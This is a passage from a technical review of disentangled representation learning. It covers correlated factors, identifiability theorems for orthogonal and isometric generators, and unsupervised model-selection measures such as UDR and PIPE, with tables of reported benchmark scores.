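The entangled codes were still fairly orderly, which makes them easy to disentangle. The best Shapes3D model could reconstruct combinations of size and orientation that had essentially zero probability in training, and it placed their codes where extending the existing grid would put them.

Träuble and colleagues used a few labelled images to find the two latents involved, fitted a linear regression from these latents to the two factors, and replaced the latents with the predictions. With 100 labels, about 0.02% of Shapes3D, the entanglement score at w = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only slightly further, to 0.15. The linear version fails for factors with no natural order, such as colour, and for codes that spread the mixture over other latents. A small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for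 colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and orientation.

Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor also worked, although the model wasn't told which factor. The Ada-GVAE often reached a perfect DCI score on Shapes3D at every level of correlation, even though the pairs came from the correlated data and always followed the same correlation. The same method failed on XYSquares, so pairs can apparently make up for correlated factors but not for an uninformative reconstruction loss.

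### Asking only that every combination be possible

Another response is to replace independence with a weaker preference. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that any value of one factor can occur with any value of another. For example, cows usually stand on grass, but a cow on sand is possible. Simon and colleagues need a similar condition in their proof for dependent factors.

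For each pair of latents, the HFS penalty combines every value of one latent in the batch with every value of the other. It finds the combination furthest from its nearest actual code and adds that distance to the loss. An empty corner in the plot of two latents therefore increases the loss, but a thinly populated one doesn't.

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on correlated images and scored them on uncorrelated ones. The table shows the median DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D, with w = 0.1 for the correlated pairs. In the last column, one factor is correlated with all the others, at w = 0.2.

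| Method | No correlation | 1 pair | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | One factor with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| β-VAE with HFS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

HFS improves the score in every column, but with three correlated pairs it is still about half of what it was without correlation. On dSprites, a single correlated pair lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.32 to 0.10, and HFS raised it only to 0.20. The weaker assumption works better than independence but is far from solving the problem.

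A more recent method is less affected by correlation. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) drops the independence penalty and instead rewards latents that still give valid results when recombined under mixing rules that the designer chooses. On Shapes3D, with correlations modelled on those of Roth and colleagues, its DCI score was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. This is encouraging, but the result comes from three seeds and one set of rendered images, and the mixing rules are themselves a strong inductive bias.

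*The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) still calls this problem "relatively underexplored" and argues that the definitions and metrics of disentanglement need rethinking for dependent factors.

### What a high benchmark score measures

The results on perturbed images suggest that a β-VAE's MIG of 0.60 on Shapes3D largely reflects how well the dataset suits the model, rather than a general ability to find factors. The factors in Shapes3D are independent and the pixels mostly change smoothly, both of which directly help VAEs. Comparisons between regularisers on such images may still be valid, but they don't show that the ranking would hold on other datasets.

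Scores tend to drop on photographs. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, the β-VAE's DCI score without any correlation was 0.71 on Shapes3D and 0.26 on MPI3D. But the lower score on MPI3D could have several causes, and its images are very different from ordinary photographs.

A test on a physical system, using other methods, points to the same conclusion. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, recorded images and sensor readings from a tunnel with a coloured light and two rotating polarisers. The experimenters set the factors, which are the light's red, green and blue levels and the polarisers' two angles. They tried three methods for recovering causally related factors, all of which use more than unlabelled images. One uses data from deliberate interventions, another uses several kinds of measurement of the same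 scene, and the third uses time sequences with a record of which factor was changed.

None of the three methods recovered all the factors. The factors found by the method that uses interventions had a mean correlation of 0.89 with the true factors on simulated images of the tunnel, but only 0.29 on real ones, probably because of noise in the light source and camera. The method that combines measurements recovered the colours but not the angles. The method for time sequences failed on both simulated and real data, so a mismatch between its assumptions and real images can't be the whole explanation. Training difficulties may be the cause. An ordinary supervised network, however, could reliably predict the colours and angles from the images.

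## Assumptions strong enough to recover factors without labels

In the experiments on changed and correlated images, models failed because the data lacked a structure that the models relied on. Theorists have looked for structures that would guarantee recovery of the factors if the data had them. Most of this work restricts the generator to a class that contains the true generator but not the scrambled one from Theorem 1.

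### Independent mechanism analysis

Gresele and colleagues took their restriction from a common principle in causal inference, that the parts of a natural process are not tuned to one another. They illustrate it with a party at which several microphones record several speakers. Where a speaker stands determines how that voice reaches the microphones. The speakers presumably didn't choose their places to suit the microphones or each other, so the effect of one voice on the recordings should have no special relation to the effect of another.

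In a generator, the effect of a factor at a given point is its column of the Jacobian. Gresele and colleagues interpret "no special relation" as perpendicular columns, because two directions drawn at random in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. They call the approach independent mechanism analysis (IMA). Its penalty is

Σⱼ log ‖cⱼ‖ − log |det J|

which is the quantity that Reizinger and colleagues later found hidden in the VAE objective, and which is zero only when the columns are perpendicular. Reordering the factors, or stretching any of them individually, doesn't change the penalty, so it ignores exactly the changes that count as harmless. The determinant requires as many observed values as factors, but Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, extended the approach to data with many more observed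 values, such as images, that lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

The penalty detects Darmois's construction, the older of the two standard false solutions. For example, a code could consist of a person's height and their rank by weight among people of the same height. Suppose that, in standard units, weight is 0.6 times height plus 0.8 times an independent deviation. We can use the deviation in place of the rank, because this only stretches one latent and doesn't change the penalty. Raising the height at a fixed deviation also raises the weight, so the height's column is (1, 0.6). Raising the deviation changes only the weight, so its column is (0, 0.8). These columns aren't perpendicular, and the penalty is ½ log 1.36, or 0.15 nats. The second column always starts with a zero, so the two can be perpendicular only if weight doesn't depend on height. Gresele and colleagues proved that every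 solution of this type has a positive penalty unless the observed variables were already independent.

The scrambled code f(s, b) is harder to detect. Suppose size and brightness are uniform between 0 and 1 and change the picture by equal amounts in perpendicular directions. At the centre, (0.5, 0.5), f is an exact rotation, so the scrambled generator's columns are also perpendicular and the penalty is zero. But at (0.9, 0.5) its columns are about 42 degrees away from perpendicular and the penalty is 0.30 nats. The scrambled generator's average penalty over the data is therefore positive, while the true generator's is zero. If both factors follow bell curves, f is the same rotation everywhere, so the penalty can't detect it.

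Gresele and colleagues confirmed this numerically. They generated 1,000 random mixtures of two factors and trained a flow to find a Darmois solution for each. Every penalty was clearly above zero. They then used the penalty in training, with five or seven factors and 50 models per setting. Models trained with a penalty weight of 0.5 or 1 recovered the factors better than those with a weight of zero, with similar results for 0.5 and 1. Even when the true generator was a random neural network, with columns that weren't quite perpendicular, the false solution usually had the larger penalty.

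These results rule out the two known families of false solutions, but the proof for the scrambled code covers only a narrow class of generators. Gresele and colleagues said they had not proved full identifiability.

### Rigid and flexible generators

For stricter conditions, full proofs do exist. The strictest is local isometry, where a small step in the latents always changes the picture by the same distance, whichever direction the step takes. Suppose two isometric generators produce the same images. The proof that they have the same factors takes three steps:

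  1. Start from a code of the first generator, produce the image, and find the second generator's code for that image. This gives a map from one set of codes to the other.

  2. Neither half of the trip changes small distances, so the map doesn't either. A smooth map with this property can only be one fixed rotation or reflection, plus a shift.

  3. The remaining ambiguity is therefore linear, and linear ICA resolves it if at most one factor follows a bell curve.

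A looser condition is that the generator is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles but can enlarge some regions more than others. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that conformal generators are identifiable too. With three or more factors, the proof uses Liouville's theorem that the only angle-preserving maps between spaces of the same dimension are combinations of shifts, rotations, uniform scaling and inversions (an inversion moves a point at distance r from some centre to distance 1/r). With two factors there are many more such maps, and the proof also needs the factors to have a limited range.

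| Generator class | Condition on the Jacobian columns | Result for independent, non-Gaussian factors |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | Perpendicular, all of length 1 | Identifiable |
| Conformal | Perpendicular, equal lengths at each point | Identifiable |
| Orthogonal (IMA) | Perpendicular, any lengths | Only a local result by 2022 |
| Volume-preserving | Span a volume of 1 | Not identifiable |
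| Unrestricted | None | Not identifiable |

Buchholz and colleagues compare the classes to materials. A solid can only shift and turn, while an incompressible fluid can also be stirred. Stirring illustrates why volume-preserving generators fail to recover the factors. If a disc inside the unit square of factor values is rotated, with its middle turning further than its rim, the square stays evenly filled and its border doesn't move, but the two factors are mixed inside the disc.

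Requiring the columns of a generator's Jacobian to be perpendicular rules out some false solutions, but not all. Buchholz and colleagues proved that any gradual deformation that preserves the data distribution and the perpendicular columns must change the generator near the edge of the factor range, not only in the interior. The proof doesn't exclude false solutions that no gradual change can reach, and they found some. For example, if the observed data form a round Gaussian cloud, the horizontal and vertical positions are independent, and so are the distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions have perpendicular columns.

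They didn't consider this a serious obstacle, because perfectly round data are unusual and polar coordinates break down at the centre, where every angle gives the same point. They conjectured that orthogonal generators are identifiable in typical cases.

### Isometry on realistic images

Of these classes, local isometry has been tested most directly on images. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, combined two existing algorithms that follow the steps of the proof. The first, Hessian eigenmaps, finds each image's nearest neighbours, runs PCA within each neighbourhood, and joins these local maps into one code. With unlimited data from an isometric generator, that code matches the factors up to a linear mixture. The second, linear ICA, then undoes the mixture. The factors only need to satisfy isometry after each is stretched individually.

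Horan and colleagues made realistic images with known factors by moving along two internal directions at a time in StyleGAN2, an image generator. In one set of cat pictures, the directions corresponded to fur colour and pose. They made eight sets of 3,000 images each, including sets of faces, cars and kitchens. Their method recovered both factors in all eight sets, while the ordinary autoencoders did no better than PCA. On the cat pictures, the method's mean correlation with the true factors was 0.97, against 0.39 for one of the autoencoders.

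This is better evidence than a result on dSprites, but the test was fairly easy for the method. There were only two factors, the method was given that number, and Horan and colleagues had chosen the directions by running PCA inside StyleGAN2, so the directions were already perpendicular. The autoencoders may also have had poor settings, and Horan and colleagues didn't claim to have searched exhaustively for better ones.

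They also argue that the assumption is mild, since an isometric description can approximate any smooth data surface as closely as desired. They acknowledge that this description need not use the factors anyone wants, and their experiments test whether it does. The method also depends on neighbouring images having similar pixels, so I expect it to fail on XYSquares.

### The 2026 theorems

Simon and colleagues returned to the orthogonal class and gave conditions for full identifiability. Their first condition, on the generator, has two parts.

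  - Each factor changes the observation in a direction perpendicular to the effects of all the others, at every point.

  - Varying several factors together reveals nothing that varying them one at a time wouldn't. To state this precisely, they take two generators in the permitted class that produce the same data and use a rotation matrix R to describe how the directions of one are turned relative to the other. If changing each factor separately leaves R unchanged at some point, to every order of derivative, then changing factors jointly must leave it unchanged too.

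Their second condition requires either that the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed, or that each factor has a bounded range and every combination of values within those ranges can occur. The second option allows strong correlations between factors, such as cows usually, but not always, standing on grass.

The ball on a field shows why the second condition is necessary. Horizontal and vertical position (x, y) have perpendicular effects, and so do the distance and angle (r, θ) from the centre, so both pairs satisfy the first condition. Now suppose the ball spends most of its time near one corner of a rectangular field, so that x and y aren't independent. Every x can still occur with every y. But on a field of 100 by 60 metres, the ball can be 55 metres from the centre only towards the corners, so not every r can occur with every θ. Of the two pairs, only (x, y)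 satisfies the second condition.

On a circular field, some combinations of x and y never occur because they fall outside the circle. Distance from the centre and angle can occur in every combination, but all angles give the same point at the centre, and the theorem requires a generator that behaves well over the whole range, including its edges. So neither description meets all the conditions.

The proof focuses on those edges. If two generators meet the conditions and produce the same data, then after each latent is stretched separately, each generator's codes fill a box, and a smooth map takes one box to the other.

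  1. A well-behaved map takes faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.

  2. Only one latent changes along an edge. Because both generators have perpendicular columns, one latent of the first code must match one latent of the second there, so R does nothing but reorder the latents and flip signs.

  3. At a corner, edges leave in every latent's direction, and R is constant along each of them. Changing any single latent therefore leaves R unchanged.

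  4. The condition on joint variation now makes R constant in every direction around the corner. The theorem assumes very smooth (analytic) generators, for which being constant in one small region means being constant everywhere.

  5. The two codes therefore differ only by order, sign and individual stretching.

The scrambled code f(s, b) fails at the first step because it maps each edge of the square to a single corner. Stirring passes that step but slants the columns.

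The fourth step needs the condition on joint variation. Without it, R could be constant along every edge and still change in the interior. The paper's title slightly overstates the role of orthogonality in enforcing identifiability, because orthogonality and the second condition don't complete the proof on their own. The joint variation condition is also awkward to check, since it concerns pairs of generators and not just the one that produced the data.

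### The flow experiments

Simon and colleagues generated synthetic data from 3, 6 or 9 factors, which were either independent or strongly dependent. They mixed a little uniform noise into the dependent factors so that every combination of factor values could occur. The generator was either conformal or a combination of polar, elliptic and similar coordinate changes, whose Jacobians have perpendicular columns but which do not preserve angles. They fitted normalizing flows with and without the IMA penalty, 30 times for each of the 24 combinations of settings, or 720 models in total.

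All the flows fitted the data about equally well. Those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly. The results were similar for independent and dependent factors, and the penalty worked for both kinds of generator. The table gives average scores for six independent factors, with two VAEs for comparison.

| Model | Mean correlation (MCC) | DCI disentanglement |
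|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 |

A separate predictor could recover the factors almost perfectly from either flow's code, so the flow without the penalty had kept the information but mixed the factors together. That flow's MCC was 0.71, so even a badly mixed code can score that high.

The penalty rewards only perpendicular columns and doesn't enforce the condition on joint variation, so that condition may matter less in practice than in the proof. But every generator in the test had perpendicular columns by design, and the flows for dependent factors were built so that every combination could occur. The experiment shows that training can find the factors when the assumptions hold, which a theorem about perfect optimisation doesn't guarantee. It provides no evidence on how often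 the assumptions hold.

Training also became less reliable with nine factors. Some flows converged to solutions in which the range of codes was folded over on itself. The columns were perpendicular almost everywhere, but the overall shape was wrong. Simon and colleagues added another loss that keeps points near the edge of the data at the edge of the code. They acknowledge that this requires some prior knowledge of the data's range, though training could succeed without it.

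### Factors defined by the pixels they change

Matthes and colleagues also define factors by how they act on the data, and they assume almost nothing about the factors' distribution. They call the general idea mechanistic independence and give several criteria for it. The simplest is that no two factors affect the same pixel at the same time. If this holds for both the true factors and a learned decoder's latents, then the latents match the factors.

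The result also requires irreducibility, meaning that no factor can be split into smaller parts that act on separate pixels. Otherwise a model could split a factor and recombine the pieces. A factor can have several dimensions, so in a scene with two separate objects, all the properties of one object could form a single factor.

This relaxes the assumptions of the 2026 theorems. The factors can be dependent, and not every combination has to occur, so their range of values can be round. The generator doesn't have to be fully invertible, as long as small changes in the factors are always visible. In return, the factors must affect disjoint pixels, which is a much stronger demand than perpendicular effects, because changes to separate pixels are always perpendicular but perpendicular changes often share pixels.

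A second criterion allows overlap, as with shadows or partly hidden objects, as long as neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's. It also requires the learned decoder to have no more non-zero derivatives than the true one, and so favours sparse decoders. Even this would probably exclude some factors in Shapes3D, because changing the colour of a plainly shaded object affects all its pixels, including those along the outline that change with its size.

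The criteria can also differ on what counts as a factor. Moving a ball right and moving it up change many of the same pixels, so its position is one two-dimensional factor under the disjoint-pixel criterion. Under the orthogonality condition, x and y are separate factors. Matthes and colleagues say that mechanistic independence has no universal definition comparable to that of statistical independence.

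### Biases built into the code or the network

Other methods build a preference into the form of the code or the decoder, without a proof that this recovers the factors. The quantised-latent autoencoder (QLAE; Hsu et al., 2023) restricts each latent to a small set of learned values and uses unusually strong weight decay, which penalises large network weights.

Limiting each latent to a few values can work against rotated codes. Suppose size and brightness each take eight values, 0 to 7, giving 64 combinations. A disentangled code needs eight values per latent. A rotated code that stores the sum of size and brightness in one latent and their difference in the other needs 15 values per latent and uses only 64 of the 225 possible pairs. If each latent can take only eight values, the rotated code no longer fits. But any reshuffling of the 64 combinations on the eight-by-eight grid does fit, so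 quantisation alone can't be enough to recover the factors. The weight decay presumably helps, because a decoder with small weights can more easily use a code in which each value always means the same thing.

Tripod (Hsu et al., 2024) combines quantisation with two more preferences, one for independent latents and one for decoders in which changing one latent has little influence on the effects of the others. The decoder preference resembles the condition on joint variation, though Tripod applies it to the decoder's output and not to the directions of its columns. Combining existing versions of the three preferences brought little benefit, and the gains came only after Hsu and colleagues adapted each one to work with the others.

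Diffusion models offer another way to recover factors without labels. In Yang and colleagues' 2024 method, the encoder turns an image into a set of tokens, one for each latent, and a diffusion model rebuilds the image from them. The diffusion model uses the tokens through cross-attention, which lets each part of the image draw more on some tokens than on others. The method has no extra regulariser, so its disentanglement has to come from the network and the diffusion process. Simon and colleagues argue that orthogonality explains why diffusion models and other image generators with orthogonality constraints succeed, but they didn't test this.

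These methods have raised scores on the standard image datasets, where the factors are independent and take values on a regular grid. Independence penalties and quantisation suit such data particularly well.

### Whether this overturns the impossibility result

The 2026 theorems are consistent with Theorem 1 because they restrict the generator. They describe one sufficient pair of the biases that Locatello and colleagues called for, one in the model and one in the data. A flow with an IMA penalty provides the model bias. The matching data bias is the assumption that the real factors act in perpendicular directions and can occur in every combination.

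The remaining disagreement is over whether orthogonality is an empirical property to check in a data set or a criterion for what counts as a meaningful factor. The two programmers described earlier publish identical sets of images, one rendered from size and brightness and the other from the scrambled numbers. If size and brightness have perpendicular effects, a learner with the penalty will return them in both cases, which is right for the first programmer and wrong for the second. Simon and colleagues would reply that the second programmer's numbers aren't factors at all, because they treat orthogonality as part of what makes something a factor.

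That reply is consistent and has some appeal, since few people would call the scrambled numbers a natural description of a picture. It also means that unlabelled images can't settle whether the method has found what somebody wanted. They can count against the assumptions if no generator with perpendicular columns fits the data, but a good fit is much weaker evidence in favour. With two factors, for example, you can always draw a grid of lines that cross at right angles on a small patch of any smooth surface, whatever process produced the data.

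Ordinary factors don't always meet the definition, either. For example, increasing the brightness of a square on a black background lightens every pixel in the square, and making the square larger lightens the pixels along its outline. Both changes lighten the outline, so their directions in pixel space can't be perpendicular. For a square 16 pixels wide whose outline pixels are half covered, the angle between the two directions is about 75 degrees. This is a small violation, and a penalty might still recover something close to size and brightness, but under a strict reading they aren't separate factors.

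The definition also depends on how the picture is stored. Suppose two factors change a pair of pixels by (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If a different contrast setting doubles the first pixel's response, the changes become (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is 3, so the new image fails the condition even though the scene and its factors are the same. The disjoint-pixel criterion doesn't have this problem, because changing a pixel's contrast doesn't alter which factors affect it.

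The condition on combinations is easier to relate to real data, and easier to violate. If one factor completely determines another, some combinations never occur, and Simon and colleagues accept that no method could then separate the two without further supervision. They apply the condition to the underlying process, so a finite data set may lack some combinations even when the condition holds. Someone then has to know, from a source other than the images, that the missing combinations are possible.

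## Choosing a good model when there are no labels

The identifiability theorems describe what perfect training would find. In practice, two VAEs trained with identical settings on the same unlabelled images can learn quite different codes, and nothing in the training records reliably shows which one separated the factors. Locatello and colleagues measured how serious this problem is, and most later work on model selection starts from their results.

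### How much depends on the seed

The 2019 version of the study covered seven image datasets and more than 12,000 models. The 2020 version added the MPI3D photographs, bringing the total to 14,400 models at 1,800 per dataset, or about 2.9 years of computing on one graphics processor of the time. Locatello and colleagues fixed the design in advance and gave every model the same network, batch size and training length. The six regularisation strengths covered a wide range for each method, such as β from 1 to 16 in the β-VAE.

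Predicting each model's disentanglement score from its settings alone separates the effects of method, regularisation strength and seed. The best such prediction is the average score of all the models with the same settings. Averaged over datasets and metrics, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the method and strength together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random seed, because nothing else differed between runs with the same settings.

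The shares vary a lot between datasets. The table shows them for MIG.

| Dataset | Method alone | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 72% | 89% | 11% |
| dSprites | 27% | 71% | 29% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 57% | 43% |
| MPI3D | 45% | 56% | 44% |
| dSprites with noisy backgrounds | 10% | 29% | 71% |

The 37% and 59% seem to be carried over from the first version. Averaging the full results for all eight datasets and seven metrics gives about 43% and 64%. These figures are higher mainly because the seventh metric, which the 2020 version added, depends little on the seed. The shares also depend on the range of strengths the researchers chose. A narrower range would have made the strength look less important and the seed more important.

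On Cars3D, a lucky run at a poor regularisation strength often beat an unlucky run at a good one. The six methods' scores overlapped heavily, and the best method and strength varied between datasets. A researcher without labels therefore can't rely on getting a disentangled code by training once with a recommended method and β.

### Why the training scores do not help

In supervised learning, people choose settings by checking the error on held-out data. The nearest equivalent without labels is to train many VAEs and keep the one with the best ELBO or the lowest reconstruction error. Locatello and colleagues computed rank correlations between the disentanglement metrics and four quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation of the sampled latents. They found some correlations, but no pattern consistent enough to choose a model by.

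This is not very surprising, since a scrambled code can fit the images as well as a disentangled one. Weaker regularisation also lowers reconstruction error, regardless of its effect on disentanglement.

### Borrowing settings from labelled images

Another option is to find good settings on a dataset with labels, such as dSprites, and use them on new images. Locatello and colleagues tested this in 10,000 random trials:

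  1. Pick a dataset, a metric and a seed at random. Among the 36 models trained with that seed, find the one with the highest score and note its method and strength.

  2. Train with those settings under another random seed, and compare the result with a model chosen completely at random. The comparison can use the same dataset or a new one, and the same metric or a new one.

The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well as the random model. (In practice the trials drew on models that already existed, so nobody had to train new ones.)

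| | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| New metric | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so settings chosen on one dataset and metric are of almost no use on a different dataset and metric. Even at 81.9%, the chosen model loses to a random one almost one time in five, and this method requires labels for the images of interest, which the researcher could have used for training. Each trial judged the settings on a single seed, so a more careful search might transfer slightly better. But when Locatello and colleagues compared median scores over all 50 seeds, good settings still transferred reliably only between dSprites and its coloured version.

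### Labels that enter through tuning

A common way to choose a model is to train many without labels and then use labels to find and report the one with the highest MIG. Locatello and colleagues argue that this method should be compared with semi-supervised and supervised ones, since it uses labels too. They also object to reporting the best seed for a fixed setting, which shows that a good model exists but not how to find it.

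Picking the best seed also inflates scores. Suppose a method's MIG is normally distributed across seeds, with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10. The best of five runs will average about 0.42, and the best of 50 about 0.52. Best scores from papers that used different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Choosing a model by eye also introduces supervision, but this is harder to notice because nobody writes down a label. A researcher looks at how the decoder's picture changes as each latent varies, and keeps the run where one latent turns the object and another recolours it. This requires already knowing that orientation and colour are the factors to look for. Choosing between a disentangled code and one scrambled version of it takes only one yes-or-no answer, but the researcher can't get that answer from the images alone.

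*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequences such as video, uses labels after training to work out which latents belong to which factor. For one model, this raised one score from 0.69 to 0.70 and another from 0.67 to 0.71, compared with matching them by hand. These small gains come from the matching, not from any change in what the model learned.

Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, reports gains on dSprites mostly as ranges over configurations, such as 9–14% on a correlation-based disentanglement score. The largest reduction in reconstruction error, 38%, comes from the best configuration, and Shi notes that the reduction was not uniform. Simon and colleagues instead report the average and spread over ten seeds for their image models, which is a much better guide to what one new run would produce.

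### Ranking models by whether they agree

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) introduced unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), the best-known method for choosing a model without labels. UDR assumes that disentangled codes resemble one another more than entangled codes do. The assumption draws on work by Rolínek and colleagues on encoder noise. If the noise pulls the latents towards the same axes in every run, successful runs should differ only in the order and sign of their latents, while failed runs should end at different rotations.

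The procedure has four steps:

  1. Train models at several strengths, with several seeds for each.

  2. Pair each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds.

  3. For each pair, measure how strongly every latent in one model matches every latent in the other, ignoring signs. The measure is either a rank correlation or the weights of a regression that predicts one model's latents from the other's.

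  4. Turn these matches into a similarity score for the pair, and give each model the median of its scores.

In step 4, each latent contributes the square of its strongest match, divided by the sum of all its matches. The pair's score is the average over all informative latents (those with a KL above 0.01) in both models.

Suppose one model has learned size and brightness, and another has learned the same two factors in the opposite order, with the sign of one reversed. Each latent has one match of 1 and one of 0, so the pair scores 1. If the second model has instead learned the first model's code rotated by 45 degrees, all the matches are 0.71 (using ordinary correlations). Each latent contributes 0.5/1.41, so the pair scores 0.35.

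Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, mostly from Locatello and colleagues' collection. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four metrics that use labels. This rose to 0.60 when they compared each model with models at every regularisation strength. The four metrics agreed with one another only slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.67. UDR's agreement with MIG ranged from 0.40 for the β-TCVAE on dSprites to 0.81 for the same method on Shapes3D.

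UDR also has an advantage over the labelled metrics. Colour, for example, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. MIG penalises a model that uses the description the dataset's creators didn't choose, but UDR can score either highly if the runs learn the same one. If they learn different ones, UDR gives good codes low scores.

Choosing a model this way requires extra training runs. The correlation with one labelled metric was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and levelled off at about 0.61 with 30 or more. Comparing each model with five others requires six seeds, so searching six regularisation strengths for one method means training 36 models.

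### Where agreement misleads

Duan and colleagues list several weaknesses of their method, UDR. If only one run in a group is disentangled, it will resemble none of the others and get a low score. UDR is therefore better at choosing a regularisation strength than at choosing a run, even though the seed accounts for much of the variance. It assumes that factors are single continuous quantities, which fits shape and other categories poorly. It also doesn't penalise a model for missing some of the factors.

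UDR also can't detect an error that every run makes. For example, Träuble and colleagues' VAEs typically mixed two strongly correlated factors in the same way, so their codes would agree closely and UDR would probably rate them highly. Duan and colleagues state the assumption for a "non-adversarial dataset", and Zietlow and colleagues showed that small changes to the data can break it when they added faint patterns to Shapes3D.

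UDR's tendency to miss factors proved serious when Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) used the score to steer training in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*. They trained 56 groups of five models in parallel. At intervals, they replaced the networks of the worst fifth of the groups with copies from the best fifth, and randomly changed the worst groups' own β, learning rate and batch size. The winning models learned only the factors that change the most pixels and then stopped improving. One dSprites model had a UDR of 0.90 but a MIG of only 0.20. A code with few active latents is easy to reproduce, so a search that rewards agreement between models favours those that learn little.

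### Learning the factors in rounds

Estermann and colleagues turned this weakness into a method, the rPU-VAE, which learns a few factors at a time:

  1. Train the population with UDR until it stops improving. On dSprites, this found the horizontal and vertical positions.

  2. Sort the images by the value of each active latent and keep only a stretch in which the value hardly changes. The remaining images all show a shape in about the same place.

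  3. Train a new population on this smaller set, where position no longer varies. The second round found size, and the third found rotation and shape.

  4. Use the latents from all the rounds as substitute labels for part of the data, and train a final population to maximise MIG against those labels.

With five seeds on dSprites and Shapes3D, the final models had higher average MIG and DCI disentanglement than the six regularised VAEs, and their scores varied much less. They did almost as well as a version trained with the true labels.

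However, the final dSprites model encoded only size and the two positions, although models from earlier rounds had also encoded rotation and shape. The version trained with true labels lost them too, so the substitute labels were not the cause. A code with no information about two of the five factors can't have a MIG above 0.6, but that is still high for dSprites. Both versions could therefore score higher than the older methods on MIG without encoding rotation or shape.

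Each round trains 280 models at once. If the first round is followed by two more for each of the three repetitions, the total is nearly 2,000 models. That is more than Locatello and colleagues trained on any one dataset, though the later rounds use far fewer images. Estermann and colleagues acknowledge that the energy use can be substantial. The method also needs a dataset that covers most combinations of factors, because step 2 would otherwise remove variation in other factors along with position. If the first round learns a mixture of two factors, the final model will learn the same mixture.

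### Testing whether latents can be recombined

Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023), in *DAVA*, judge a model by the pictures its decoder makes from recombined latents. They call their measure PIPE. It compares two sets of pictures from the same decoder. For the first, the model encodes real images and decodes them again. For the second, it draws each latent separately, as if the latents were independent, and decodes the result. A separate network, the discriminator, then learns to tell the two sets apart, and the score is

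PIPE = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

The score is 1 if the discriminator can only guess (an accuracy of 0.5) and 0 if it is always right. A decoder will score badly if it draws half a square joined to half a heart when its latents are recombined.

PIPE needs only one trained model and a discriminator, so unlike UDR it can rate a single run. However, Estermann and Wattenhofer accept that a high score is necessary for disentanglement but not sufficient. The scrambled code from Theorem 1 has independent latents, so drawing them separately changes nothing and it gets a perfect score. A high score is necessary only when the factors themselves are independent. If large objects in the data are usually dark, a disentangled model will generate large bright ones when its latents are recombined. The discriminator will detect these, which lowers the model's score.

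They tested the measure on 60 models per dataset, a mix of FactorVAEs and β-TCVAEs. The table gives the range of rank correlations between each label-free measure and three labelled scores (MIG, DCI disentanglement and the FactorVAE metric). AbstractDSprites is a coloured variant of dSprites, and ModelCentrality is a later variant of UDR.

| Measure | Shapes3D | AbstractDSprites | MPI3D (rendered) |
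|---|---|---|---|
| PIPE | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.42 to 0.64 | 0.24 to 0.54 |
| UDR | 0.35 to 0.58 | 0.13 to 0.43 | −0.30 to −0.11 |
| ModelCentrality | 0.15 to 0.36 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.29 to 0.67 |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.14 to 0.36 | 0.37 to 0.50 | −0.57 to −0.25 |

Only PIPE worked reasonably well on all three datasets. On the rendered MPI3D images, choosing the models with the highest UDR would on average have selected less disentangled ones. The correlation between reconstruction loss and disentanglement also changed sign there, which supports Locatello and colleagues' warning about that measure. However, Estermann and Wattenhofer used only five seeds per setting, and even with a correlation of 0.6 one could easily pick a bad run.

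Like UDR, PIPE can favour a model that has learned less. In the extreme case, FactorVAEs on the rendered MPI3D images scored 0.99 because their decoders produced the same image whatever the latents were, so recombined images were identical to reconstructions. Estermann and Wattenhofer noticed the fault by inspecting the models and excluded those scores, but anyone using PIPE alone would have chosen these models. One of their milder examples is a model that ignored one factor, shape, and produced more convincing recombined images than a model with better reconstructions.

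### Adjusting the strength during training

DAVA, the training method that accompanies PIPE, uses the discriminator to set the regularisation strength during training. It starts with a small information budget, as in the AnnealedVAE. While the discriminator can't distinguish the two sets of pictures, DAVA raises the budget so that the code can represent more factors. When the discriminator starts to distinguish them, DAVA stops raising the budget and puts more weight on fooling the discriminator.

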